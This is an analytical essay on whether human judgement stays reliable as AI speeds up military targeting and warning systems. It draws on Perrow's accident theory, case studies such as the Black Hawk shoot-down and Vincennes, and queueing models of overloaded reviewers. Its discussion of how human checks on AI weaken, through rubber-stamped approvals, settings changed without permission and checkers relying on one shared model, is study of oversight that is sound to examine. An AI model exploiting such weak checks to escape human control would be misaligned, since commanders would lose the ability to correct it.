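# Whether human decision-making can remain reliable in complex, AI-accelerated strategic systems

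## The question and the argument behind it

States rely on radars, satellites, communications networks, written procedures and large staffs when they decide whether to use force. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing part of the work that precedes these decisions, including sorting sensor data, drafting assessments and proposing options. Officers, scholars and officials disagree about whether the people who make the final choice can still make it well, and about what to do if they cannot.

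In practice, the question concerns people who have only a few minutes to decide whether to act on what a machine has prepared. One example is a targeting officer with a list of targets that software has compiled from drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals. Another is a president who receives a warning of incoming missiles and must decide on a nuclear launch before the missiles land. Either can accept what the machine presents, reject it or wait for more information, but the target may move or the missiles may land in the meantime. Neither has time to redo the analysis, so each must judge the result without seeing most of the work behind it.

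### Terms

A *strategic system* is the set of sensors, forces, communications, procedures and people through which a state and its rivals detect threats and decide on the use of force. The definition includes rivals because each side's sensors watch the other's forces, so a precaution by one side can appear as a warning to the other.

A decision is *reliable* if it is right given the available evidence, is made in time, and rests on reasons that the decider could check. A reliable decision can still turn out badly if the best available evidence was misleading. An officer who approves a correct target list without reading it has not decided reliably, even if the approval comes in time, because the officer would have approved a wrong list just as quickly.

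The terms *decision window* and *tempo* are easy to confuse. The decision window is the time between a warning and the last moment when a choice still matters. Tempo is the rate at which people must make decisions. A nuclear warning brings a very short window but may come once in a career, whereas a bombing campaign may allow a fair amount of time for each target but still wear down the staff because there are so many targets.

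A *decision support system* is software that gathers, sorts or recommends, and leaves the choice to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. Early systems followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. *Delegation* gives a machine authority to act without a person approving each action. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve every action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

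These labels describe formal authority, which is not the same as control. A person who has two seconds to approve each action may have little more control than one who only watches. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so the vocabulary of weapons law doesn't settle much either. It is usually more informative to ask which actions a given machine may take without approval and who could stop it.

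Humans can hand decisions to AI one task at a time. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks, has been building a workforce of AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) since April 2026. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that his staff decides for each task whether an agent may do it alone or a human should check it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said that all the work has a human in the loop for now, and that the command plans to give the agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. Delegation of this sort happens through many small permissions, and there may never be a single moment when anyone decides for or against it.

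### The decision cycle

Military writers usually describe decisions with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a cycle that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, proposed. A commander gathers information, makes sense of it, chooses a course of action and carries it out, then observes the results and starts again. In the popular version, the side that completes the cycle faster wins.

Boyd's own account was richer and, as Johnson (2022) stresses in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, gave the central place to orientation, the picture of the world that people bring to new information from their culture, their experience and the unfolding situation. Orientation governs what a commander notices and which options come to mind. Critics find the OODA loop too abstract and of little use beyond air combat, for problems such as nuclear brinkmanship or insurgency. Johnson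 concedes that it is an analogy and not a tested model. It is still useful for showing where machines enter the decision process.

AI speeds up observation most clearly. Software can recognise vehicles and weapons in video, and can search intercepted messages far faster than analysts can read them. AI also speeds up orientation in part, by merging separate feeds into one picture that language models turn into a briefing. For the decide step, Wood and colleagues describe a support system that generates, evaluates and ranks courses of action. Action gets faster where machines pass orders straight to weapons, or where someone has delegated the action.

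A trial at Nellis Air Force Base suggests the size of the effect on the decide step. According to an article on headquarters staffs in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were rated viable. However, the vendor had cleaned and translated all the data beforehand, and the exercise lasted two weeks. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The trial is good evidence that machines generate options quickly once people have prepared the problem, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform in a war without that preparation.

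The person still has to do the part of orientation that Boyd cared about, which is knowing what the picture means and what may be missing from it. Johnson argues that machines cannot do this, but he wrote in 2022, before militaries had today's language models, so his claim needs testing against newer systems. It is clearer that the human task has changed. An officer who once built an analysis now has to question a finished one, and the *War on the Rocks* article rightly treats that as a different kind of mental work.

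### What is in use in 2026

The Maven Smart System is the most important of the American systems. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, an attempt to relieve analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and the software company Palantir later built it into a full command-and-control platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence. It marks potential targets on the operator's map with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines. Another component proposes a munition and an aircraft or other weapons platform for each target. The head of the US agency for geospatial intelligence said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

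US forces used Maven heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Officials say it helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. That averages about one target every three minutes across the entire command, not for any one officer. Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, also ran Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during the operation, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

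The fullest official account is the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a House subcommittee in May (Stanley, 2026). Stanley said that Maven had over 50,000 users, from forward-deployed operators up to the President, and that together with a companion data platform it had enabled strikes on upwards of 13,000 targets. He said the two had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but later in the statement he said the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not specify when either period starts or ends, and the difference between seconds and hours greatly affects how long a person has to think. His office runs the programme, and he was addressing the legislators who oversee it. The strike total does not show how many targets the software had identified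 correctly.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The department states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In the terms above, this is decision support with a human in the loop. But MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes the department's plans as placing humans in "supervisory roles", which could equally mean a human on the loop. Whether commanders are in the loop or on it in practice will depend on how many options they receive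 and how much time they have for each.

GenAI.mil is much further from the use of force. The Pentagon opened this portal for commercial language models in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the department intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Claude is absent because Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that more than 1.7 million people have used the portal. The portal isn't used to launch weapons, but staff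 papers shape what commanders believe, and staff now use language models to help write them.

The spread has continued. An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened Maven to every Marine Corps command. In the same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to fix an acquisition system that lags behind technology (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2 December 2026).

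### The argument in premises

Some analysts conclude from developments like these that states can no longer rely on human judgement at critical points. The full argument has five premises.

1. Strategic systems are complex and tightly coupled. Their parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see (the sociologist Charles Perrow's *interactive complexity*), and there is so little slack between steps that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it (his *tight coupling*).
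2. AI raises tempo. Machines find more targets, warnings and options per hour, on both sides, and each side feels pressure to answer at the other's speed.
3. Human capacity is fixed. People cannot read, remember or weigh evidence much faster than their predecessors did, and stress and fatigue make them worse at it.
4. Organisations do not make up the difference. Staffs and procedures spread the load over many people, but they lose time and information on the way. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a recent case against which to test this.
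5. A person who checks a machine does not restore reliability. Checkers tend to follow the machine's advice even when it is wrong (*automation bias*), or lack the time and the means to find the error.

Therefore, the argument concludes, states should automate more of the decision.

People can and do accept some of these claims while rejecting others. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics gave this warning at a Washington hearing in September 2026. The warning is close to premises 2 and 3 combined, but the critics offered it as an objection to the technology. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, also starts from compressed decision cycles and human stress. He ends by calling for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, which would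 do little good if premise 5 is true. The *War on the Rocks* article grants that no commander can absorb all the data and that a human in the loop can be a weak safeguard, but it proposes smaller and more expert staffs, which in effect denies premise 4. Johnson accepts that war is complex and unpredictable, and infers from this that human involvement becomes more important.

One can also favour automation without accepting any of the five. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the October conference where Eubank also spoke that defenders must adopt the technology because hostile actors may use it regardless of the rules. That argument is about competition and would hold even if human judgement were highly reliable.

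Even if people do badly, it does not follow that more should be automated. That conclusion also requires the premise that machines would do better at the same task under the same conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to deceive them. Automating the search of drone video, the ranking of options and the release of a weapon are also separate proposals, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that an objection to one type of military AI will not always apply to another.

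Opponents of the conclusion reply in three main ways. Some say that states partly choose the pressure, because they design their own forces and procedures and could leave themselves more time. This bears on premise 2 and on how much of the tight coupling in premise 1 is unavoidable. Others dispute premises 3, 4 and 5, saying that people and organisations can adapt through training, better design and different staffing. A third group does not dispute the premises but challenges the argument's unstated comparison between people and machines, saying that machines may fail worse than the people they replace. These replies are compatible, but they point to different policies. People who make the first reply will start with force posture and agreements with rivals, those who make the second with training and the design of staffs, and those who make the third with limits on delegation.

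## How complexity and tight coupling produce accidents

The premise that strategic systems are complex and tightly coupled comes from research on industrial accidents. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies, because of how their parts fit together, will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. If he is right, and if military command resembles those technologies, the people in it can make disastrous decisions even when they are careful and well trained.

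Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when more than half of the reactor core melted. Four things failed that day. Three of the failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, according to *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory. The operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as their training required, which made matters worse. The whole core could have melted if a newcomer to the control room had not seen, about two hours in, what the others had missed.

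Perrow uses the term *system accident* for an accident in which several small failures interact in a way that no designer anticipated and no procedure or training covered. Component failure accidents, where one part breaks and the damage follows a path people understand, are far more common. He calls system accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, though he expects them to be rare.

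### Two dimensions, four kinds of system

Two properties determine how vulnerable a system is to accidents. One is whether its parts interact in a *linear* or a *complex* way. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown halfway along will not unexpectedly disturb a machine near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex because a fault in one stage can appear as a strange reading somewhere else. Complex systems have feedback loops, parts that serve several functions, and operators who must infer what is happening from indirect information.

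The other property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, people cannot delay or reorder the steps, and the only spare capacity is what the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace an absent teacher or retract a bad decision before much harm follows.

The two properties give four kinds of system, and Perrow matched each to a way of distributing authority.

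| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways. Failures spread fast, but people understand them. Central control works. | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, military early warning. Failures spread fast and confuse the operators. Central and local control are both necessary. |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices. Failures are clear and slow to spread. Either kind of control works. | Universities, research firms. Failures are confusing but slow to spread. Local control works. |

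Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need two conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling leaves no time to consult, and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, so authority has to be central and responses decided in advance. But when small failures combine in unfamiliar ways, only the people closest to the fault can work out what is happening, so they need to be free to use their own judgement. Perrow doubts that an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at the same time, and he found no remedy short of redesigning the system, which would make it less efficient.

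In air defence, for example, headquarters has to set the rules for firing in advance because a missile may arrive within minutes. But the operator at the radar may be the only person who notices that a track is behaving oddly. An operator who must follow the rules can't act on that knowledge, but if every operator may depart from them, headquarters can no longer predict what its own batteries will do.

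### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts started from a different observation, that some organisations operate dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Working together at the University of California, Berkeley, they studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and their work became known as high-reliability theory.

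These organisations train constantly, study their near misses, and have people check and back up one another's work. Their leaders treat safety as a goal alongside performance. They also shift authority as circumstances change. An aircraft carrier's crew follows the ordinary hierarchy in routine work, but when something goes wrong the people with the most relevant experience take over, and even a junior sailor on the flight deck can halt a landing. This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the same organisation can switch between centralised and decentralised control.

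The strongest criticism is that these organisations work under favourable conditions. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that their systems were never both complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. Carriers can delay or divert aircraft, and the researchers observed them in peacetime, when the main goal was to get aircraft safely on and off the deck. La Porte himself, writing with Paula Consolini, described organisations that knew almost everything technical about their work.

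Dulac and colleagues also question how the researchers identified reliable organisations. Roberts asked how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and classed it as highly reliable if the answer was tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues argue that almost any surviving organisation would pass this test, because one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities.

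Even so, the research shows that people can do dangerous work very reliably when they understand the technology, repeat the task often and have some slack. Some military work meets these conditions, but deciding on nuclear retaliation does not, because nobody has had the chance to learn from thousands of real cases.

Air traffic control is also evidence against any fatalism in Perrow's theory. Perrow himself credits separation rules and narrow air lanes with making it less tightly coupled than it once was. Dulac and colleagues fault him for treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when designers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts. This criticism is a little unfair to his later writing, which recommends both. On either account, designers and commanders choose some of a system's coupling, usually to gain speed or economy.

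### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured high-reliability theory, because the organisations in charge had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and the Cold War passed without an accidental nuclear war. Sagan searched the records for accidents and near misses, including false warnings of attack, and asked which theory better explained what he found.

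Sagan's findings went against high-reliability theory. As Perrow summarises them, safety efforts fell short for two reasons. People working under great uncertainty could attend to only some of the problems they faced, so unexpected failures combined in ways they could hardly follow. Units within the nuclear establishment also had their own interests to protect. Training was ineffective, units often did not learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew were counterproductive.

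Perrow is hardly neutral about a comparison that favoured his own theory. Someone who gives more weight to outcomes than to near misses could read the same record as a success for the organisations. But the near misses show that a clean record is weak evidence of a safe system, since luck can also produce a clean record.

Critics also say that normal accident theory is hard to prove wrong. Any accident in a complex, tightly coupled system supports it, and because the theory holds that such accidents are rare, a long period without one doesn't count against it. Andrew Hopkins, in a 1999 article on the theory's limits, objected that Perrow's two dimensions lack clear measures, which lets an analyst call a system complex after it has failed. The theory also covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests, since Perrow excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez and the loss of the space shuttle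 Challenger, which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes.

He partly answers this by citing studies that have since measured complexity and coupling in petrochemical plants, with results that he says support the theory. He also conceded that his own kind of analysis had led to a wrong expectation about the year 2000 computer rollover. Many small systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. The theory is therefore more useful for finding weak points in a particular system than for predicting when it will fail.

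### Why redundancy disappoints

Engineers usually respond to unreliable parts by adding backups. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, both fail together once in ten thousand times. In practice, safeguards often share a power supply, a data source, a designer or a mistaken assumption, so a single shared fault can disable both, which is called a common-cause failure.

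A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the probability that one safeguard fails, and *b* the share of its failures that come from a cause common to both. Both fail if the common cause occurs, which has probability *bq*, or if each fails separately at the same time:

P(both fail) = *bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

If *q* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and separate failures that happen to coincide contribute only 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, more than ten times the 0.0001 expected if the safeguards were independent. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

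Making safeguards different from one another is far more effective than adding more of the same. With the same numbers, a third safeguard that shares the common cause would reduce the total only to about 0.0010. Keeping two safeguards but reducing *b* from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce it to about 0.0002.

Backups can also cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Sagan found a military example at Thule in Greenland, where American bombers patrolled near a US early-warning radar to report whether a loss of contact with it meant an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968, one crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If a bomb had detonated, Sagan argued, headquarters might have mistaken the explosion for the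 start of a Soviet attack.

### The Black Hawk shoot-down

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds, and the helicopters carried allied officers and Kurdish civilians. Perrow notes that the weather was clear, that the helicopters were on an announced flight plan and that the area had seen no enemy action for a year. (He mistakenly places the incident over Iran in 1991.) An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a team of controllers aboard, was watching the zone.

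Several safeguards should have prevented the attack, and each failed for an ordinary reason.

- **The entry rule.** Written orders kept other aircraft out of the zone until fighters had searched it. Army helicopters had come to enter earlier as a matter of routine. The fighter pilots did not know this and believed that they were the first to arrive.
- **The radio.** Aircraft were supposed to change frequency on entering the zone. The helicopters habitually stayed on the frequency for the journey there, so they and the fighters could not hear each other.
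- **The identification signal.** The helicopters' transponders were set to the code for Turkish airspace, where they had taken off, and not to the one for the zone. The fighters' electronic query therefore brought no friendly answer, and a second identification system gave no steady reply either.
- **The controllers.** The AWACS crew had spoken to the helicopters earlier but lost track of them among the mountains. When the fighters reported two unknown contacts, nobody on the AWACS told them that friendly helicopters were in the area.
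- **The visual check.** The fighters flew past for a look. The lead pilot took the Black Hawks, which had large external fuel tanks, for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and his wingman did not contradict him.

Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational scholar, reconstructed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He used the term *practical drift* for the process by which what people do slowly departs from written procedures. Planners write strict rules for the worst case. On most days the units hardly depend on one another, so the rules look excessive, and each unit adjusts them to suit its own work. These changes make sense locally, and nothing bad happens for a long time. Then a rare situation makes the units depend closely on one another again, and each follows its own habits while assuming that the others still follow the original rules.

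The entry rule, the radio and the transponder code all depended on Army helicopter crews and Air Force fighter crews following the same procedures, but the two services' procedures had diverged over several years. The three safeguards were therefore less independent than they looked, and *b* in the formula above was much higher than anyone realised.

The case is awkward for high-reliability theory, because the local flexibility that the theory's proponents admire on a carrier deck is hard to distinguish from drift until something goes wrong. Drift also limits what an inquiry can achieve. Perrow points out that only one of more than a thousand sorties had gone wrong, and judges that the hundreds of corrective steps taken afterwards were largely irrelevant. More rules would not have stopped the drift, since the units had already stopped following the existing ones.

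### Flaws that precede the operator

Perrow, the high-reliability researchers and Snook concentrate on organisations already using a technology. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that many military accidents originate years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do. The US military has usually bought software by a "waterfall" process, which runs in sequence from written requirements through design, coding and testing to deployment. Operators see the product near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

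His clearest example is the Patriot air defence battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran, and it had been running for a long time. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that operators would leave the computer on for so long. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but the failure wasn't a system accident in Perrow's sense, because people understood the fault and had already written the correction.

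The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 is harder to classify. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s an engineer at RCA, the contractor, had pressed for a display of how fast a target's altitude was changing. Managers declined, citing limited screen space, the risk of information overload and the radar's imprecision. The crew therefore had to compare successive altitude readings themselves during combat, and they had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

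One reconstruction adds a possible interaction of the kind Perrow described. The system may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received the Navy aircraft's data. Ding argues that the designers should have foreseen the risk of reassigning numbers and at least had the system alert the operator, though some accounts treat this as a freak coincidence.

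Ding finds the same pattern in the 2003 Iraq War, when three of the Patriot's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft. Exercises had already shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe. He finds it again in the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The crew could not use the ship's navigation system as designed, and the captain had drifted into running it in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in protections.

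Ding offers the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as a contrast. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development unit, which works in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

This evidence has a weakness that Perrow identified in accident investigations generally. Investigators blame the conditions they find but rarely examine places where the same conditions existed and nothing went wrong. Much American military software was developed through the waterfall process, and most of it never contributed to the shooting down of an airliner. Kabul is a single short mission with lower stakes, as Ding admits. He shows convincingly that several errors blamed on operators had earlier causes, but it is still uncertain how much the waterfall process raises the overall risk of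 accidents.

### What AI adds

Military AI is software, so it has these problems too. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, points out that AI can act only through a surrounding system of people, processes and machines, whose ways of failing are already well understood. But machine learning changes some details of how such systems fail.

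AI makes it harder for operators to see how a component works. With older software, an engineer could in principle trace a wrong output to a line of code. A trained model derives its output from patterns in data, and even its developers may be unable to explain why it labelled a lorry as a missile launcher. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes an imaginary system that advises leaders on whether to use force. The system learned about an adversary's movements from civilian data that people had labelled in peacetime, so it may misread those movements when war is approaching. Its data feeds also arrive with different delays, so it may combine information from different times into a picture of a situation that never existed. A leader who receives a surprising recommendation has no ready way to tell whether it is correct or the result of a fault.

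Such a fault can be small. *The Missing Variable* (2025) gives the example of a minor sensor glitch that affects an AI system's output and, combined with an operator's slight doubts, causes a critical warning to go unheeded. The Three Mile Island accident had the same structure on a larger scale.

Updates are another source of unplanned interactions. A new version of a model can behave differently across many tasks, including ones its developers did not mean to change. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new version of one model can fundamentally alter how a group of interacting AI agents behaves, and recommends retesting any updated agent. This complicates Ding's remedy, because short development cycles bring in operators' knowledge sooner but also produce more versions. Each new version may invalidate earlier tests and the habits operators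 formed on the previous one. Ding himself doubts that continuous delivery suits nuclear command and control. Two former heads of operational testing at the Pentagon, writing in War on the Rocks (2025), welcomed software-defined systems but warned against fielding them without rigorous testing.

Shared models and data may be the most serious addition, because they undermine redundancy. Suppose that two analysts check each other's work, that each is wrong in one case out of a hundred, and that half of each one's errors come from a model they both use. With *b* = 0.5, the formula gives a joint error rate of about 0.005, fifty times the rate if their errors were independent. These figures are also invented, but the arrangement is realistic now that so many staff work from one platform, Maven. Machines can have a similar problem. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists strong coupling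 as a risk, meaning that agents that are too closely connected and too similar can spread errors faster. The 2010 Flash Crash showed how quickly automated trading systems can drive one another's actions.

AI also worsens Perrow's dilemma over authority. Johnson, in an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects AI to push decisions both down to junior leaders and up to generals. Junior leaders will have to judge in real time whether to trust or adjust an algorithm, with consequences far beyond their unit. Generals with live pictures of the battlefield will be tempted to direct small units themselves. If both happen at once, junior leaders with local knowledge and the generals above them may issue conflicting instructions.

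Several recent writers apply Perrow to military AI, and they disagree about what follows. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, argues that automation couples military systems more tightly. Once software has classified an uncertain sensor reading as hostile and put it on a shared display, decisions at every level of command start from that classification. He concludes that institutions must protect human judgement. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, think the danger comes from the operators. They expect overloaded operators to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission. These shortcuts would become routine, as the helicopter crews' habits did, because they solve an immediate problem. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons which decide without human intervention are probably inevitable.

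Both analyses are conceptual. Vuletić says that he presents propositions, not tested results, while Hill and Gerras support their forecast with a few remarks from Israeli officers about a targeting system. Perrow's theory alone cannot settle the disagreement. Removing the operator removes a source of drift but also a source of slack. At Three Mile Island, a person with a fresh view recognised the problem.

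*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly advises anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment to describe the interactions that actually occur in it. For a targeting platform, that means finding out which feeds share a source, which checks rely on the same model, what happens downstream when a label is wrong, and whether anyone can hold back a recommendation for an hour without losing the target. If someone can, the system may be complex but is not yet tightly coupled.

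## How AI changes the time and workload of a decision

An officer can delay acting on a recommendation for an hour only if the target will still be there and other recommendations are not piling up. AI affects both conditions because it shortens the steps around a human decision and increases the number of decisions that reach each person. Simple arithmetic shows how far either effect can go before the person becomes the bottleneck.

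### The step that stays slow

Suppose that a targeting cycle takes 60 minutes. An officer spends 10 of them deciding, and machines and other staff need the remaining 50. If AI makes everything except the decision 100 times faster, the 50 minutes shrink to half a minute and the whole cycle to 10.5 minutes. After that, no improvement in the machines can save more than another 30 seconds. With *D* for the decision time, *R* for the rest of the cycle and *s* for the factor by which the rest speeds up,

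cycle time = *D* + *R*/*s*

so the cycle can never be shorter than *D*. Computer engineers know this relationship as Amdahl's law.

The officer works exactly as before, but the officer's share of the cycle time has risen from 17 to 95 percent. Anyone who wants a faster cycle will therefore focus on the officer's part. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, and that an adversary who removes the person can run orders of magnitude faster.

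In the example, removing the officer would cut the cycle from 10.5 minutes to half a minute, which is 21 times faster. A ten-minute delay makes no difference to an attack on a bunker, but it is too long if a missile will land in eight minutes. The formula also treats *D* as fixed, although AI can change it in either direction. The officer may decide sooner with a clear summary, but may take longer to accept or reject a surprising conclusion that nobody can explain.

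### A reviewer as a queue

The calculation so far follows one case from start to finish. In a bombing campaign, each case also has to wait for the ones ahead of it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple standard model for this. Let *m* be the number of cases that one reviewer can handle per hour and *a* the number that arrive per hour. As long as *a* is smaller than *m*, the mean time between a case's arrival and the end of its review is

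1/(*m* − *a*) hours

A reviewer who needs five minutes a case on average can handle 12 an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time until a case is finished | Cases that take more than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 15 | 100% | No stable average | Eventually almost all |

Delays become serious well before the reviewer reaches full capacity. Going from 6 to 11 arrivals an hour almost doubles the work but makes the average case take six times as long. Random arrivals sometimes come close together, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little time to catch up. At 15 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by three cases an hour on average, so 30 are waiting after a ten-hour shift. The last column matters when targets move, because a reviewer with 11 arrivals an hour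 will usually be too late for a vehicle that leaves within half an hour.

If software sends 60 cases an hour and the reviewer should be busy no more than 90 percent of the time, each review can take at most 54 seconds. Even at that speed, the average case takes nine minutes from arrival to decision, most of it spent waiting. Keeping the five-minute review would require six reviewers, each busy 83 percent of the time.

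The model assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate. Review times also vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. A single reviewer takes the cases in order, without tiring or dropping any. The results are long-run averages. Real work departs from these assumptions in ways that can shorten or lengthen the average time. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average at 11 arrivals an hour would fall from 60 minutes to about 33. Arrivals in bursts, which are likely in combat, would increase the average.

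The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer keeps a steady pace while the queue grows. People who fall behind tend to hurry, skip steps or find another way to clear the backlog.

### The chocolate factory

That reaction is central to Hill and Gerras's case against relying on human approval in fast wars. They published it in September 2024, according to War Room's *Beyond Intuition*, although some copies of the essay are dated 2026. Their case is therefore a forecast from before the Iran war, not an account of it.

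The image comes from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates passing on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor returns, sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through, and orders the belt to go faster.

Hill and Gerras argue that combining human and machine abilities does not guarantee better performance, because the person may slow down a system that engineers built to run at machine speed. Their essay disputes the common view that humans working with AI will outperform either alone because each has useful abilities the other lacks.

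They expect the failure to develop in three steps.

1. **Demand.** More sensors, more autonomous weapons and closer links between units create more decisions, and more complicated ones. The people who make them have less control over the clock.
2. **Bottleneck.** Cases pile up in front of each person. The delays compound, because by the time someone approves a recommendation, the situation it described has changed.
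3. **Improvisation.** The gap between what people are supposed to do and what they can do becomes hard to bear. They could ask for help, but their colleagues are equally overloaded. They could give up, but military culture discourages it. So they invent shortcuts.

In the queue model, each shortcut is attractive because it shortens the queue. An officer who approves twenty strikes as one package has cut the arrivals to a twentieth, but knows much less about each strike. Hill and Gerras note that such an officer is on the loop, although everyone still says "in the loop". An officer who accepts recommendations without following the checking procedure has raised *m*. Changing the settings can also cut arrivals or raise *m*. The officer might mark cases as less urgent so that they go to a lower level, extend the deadlines, ask for summaries instead of details, or let the machine settle more cases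 alone. All of these shorten the queue without adding scrutiny. A commander who watches only the length of the queue will conclude, like the supervisor in the factory, that the staff can take on more work.

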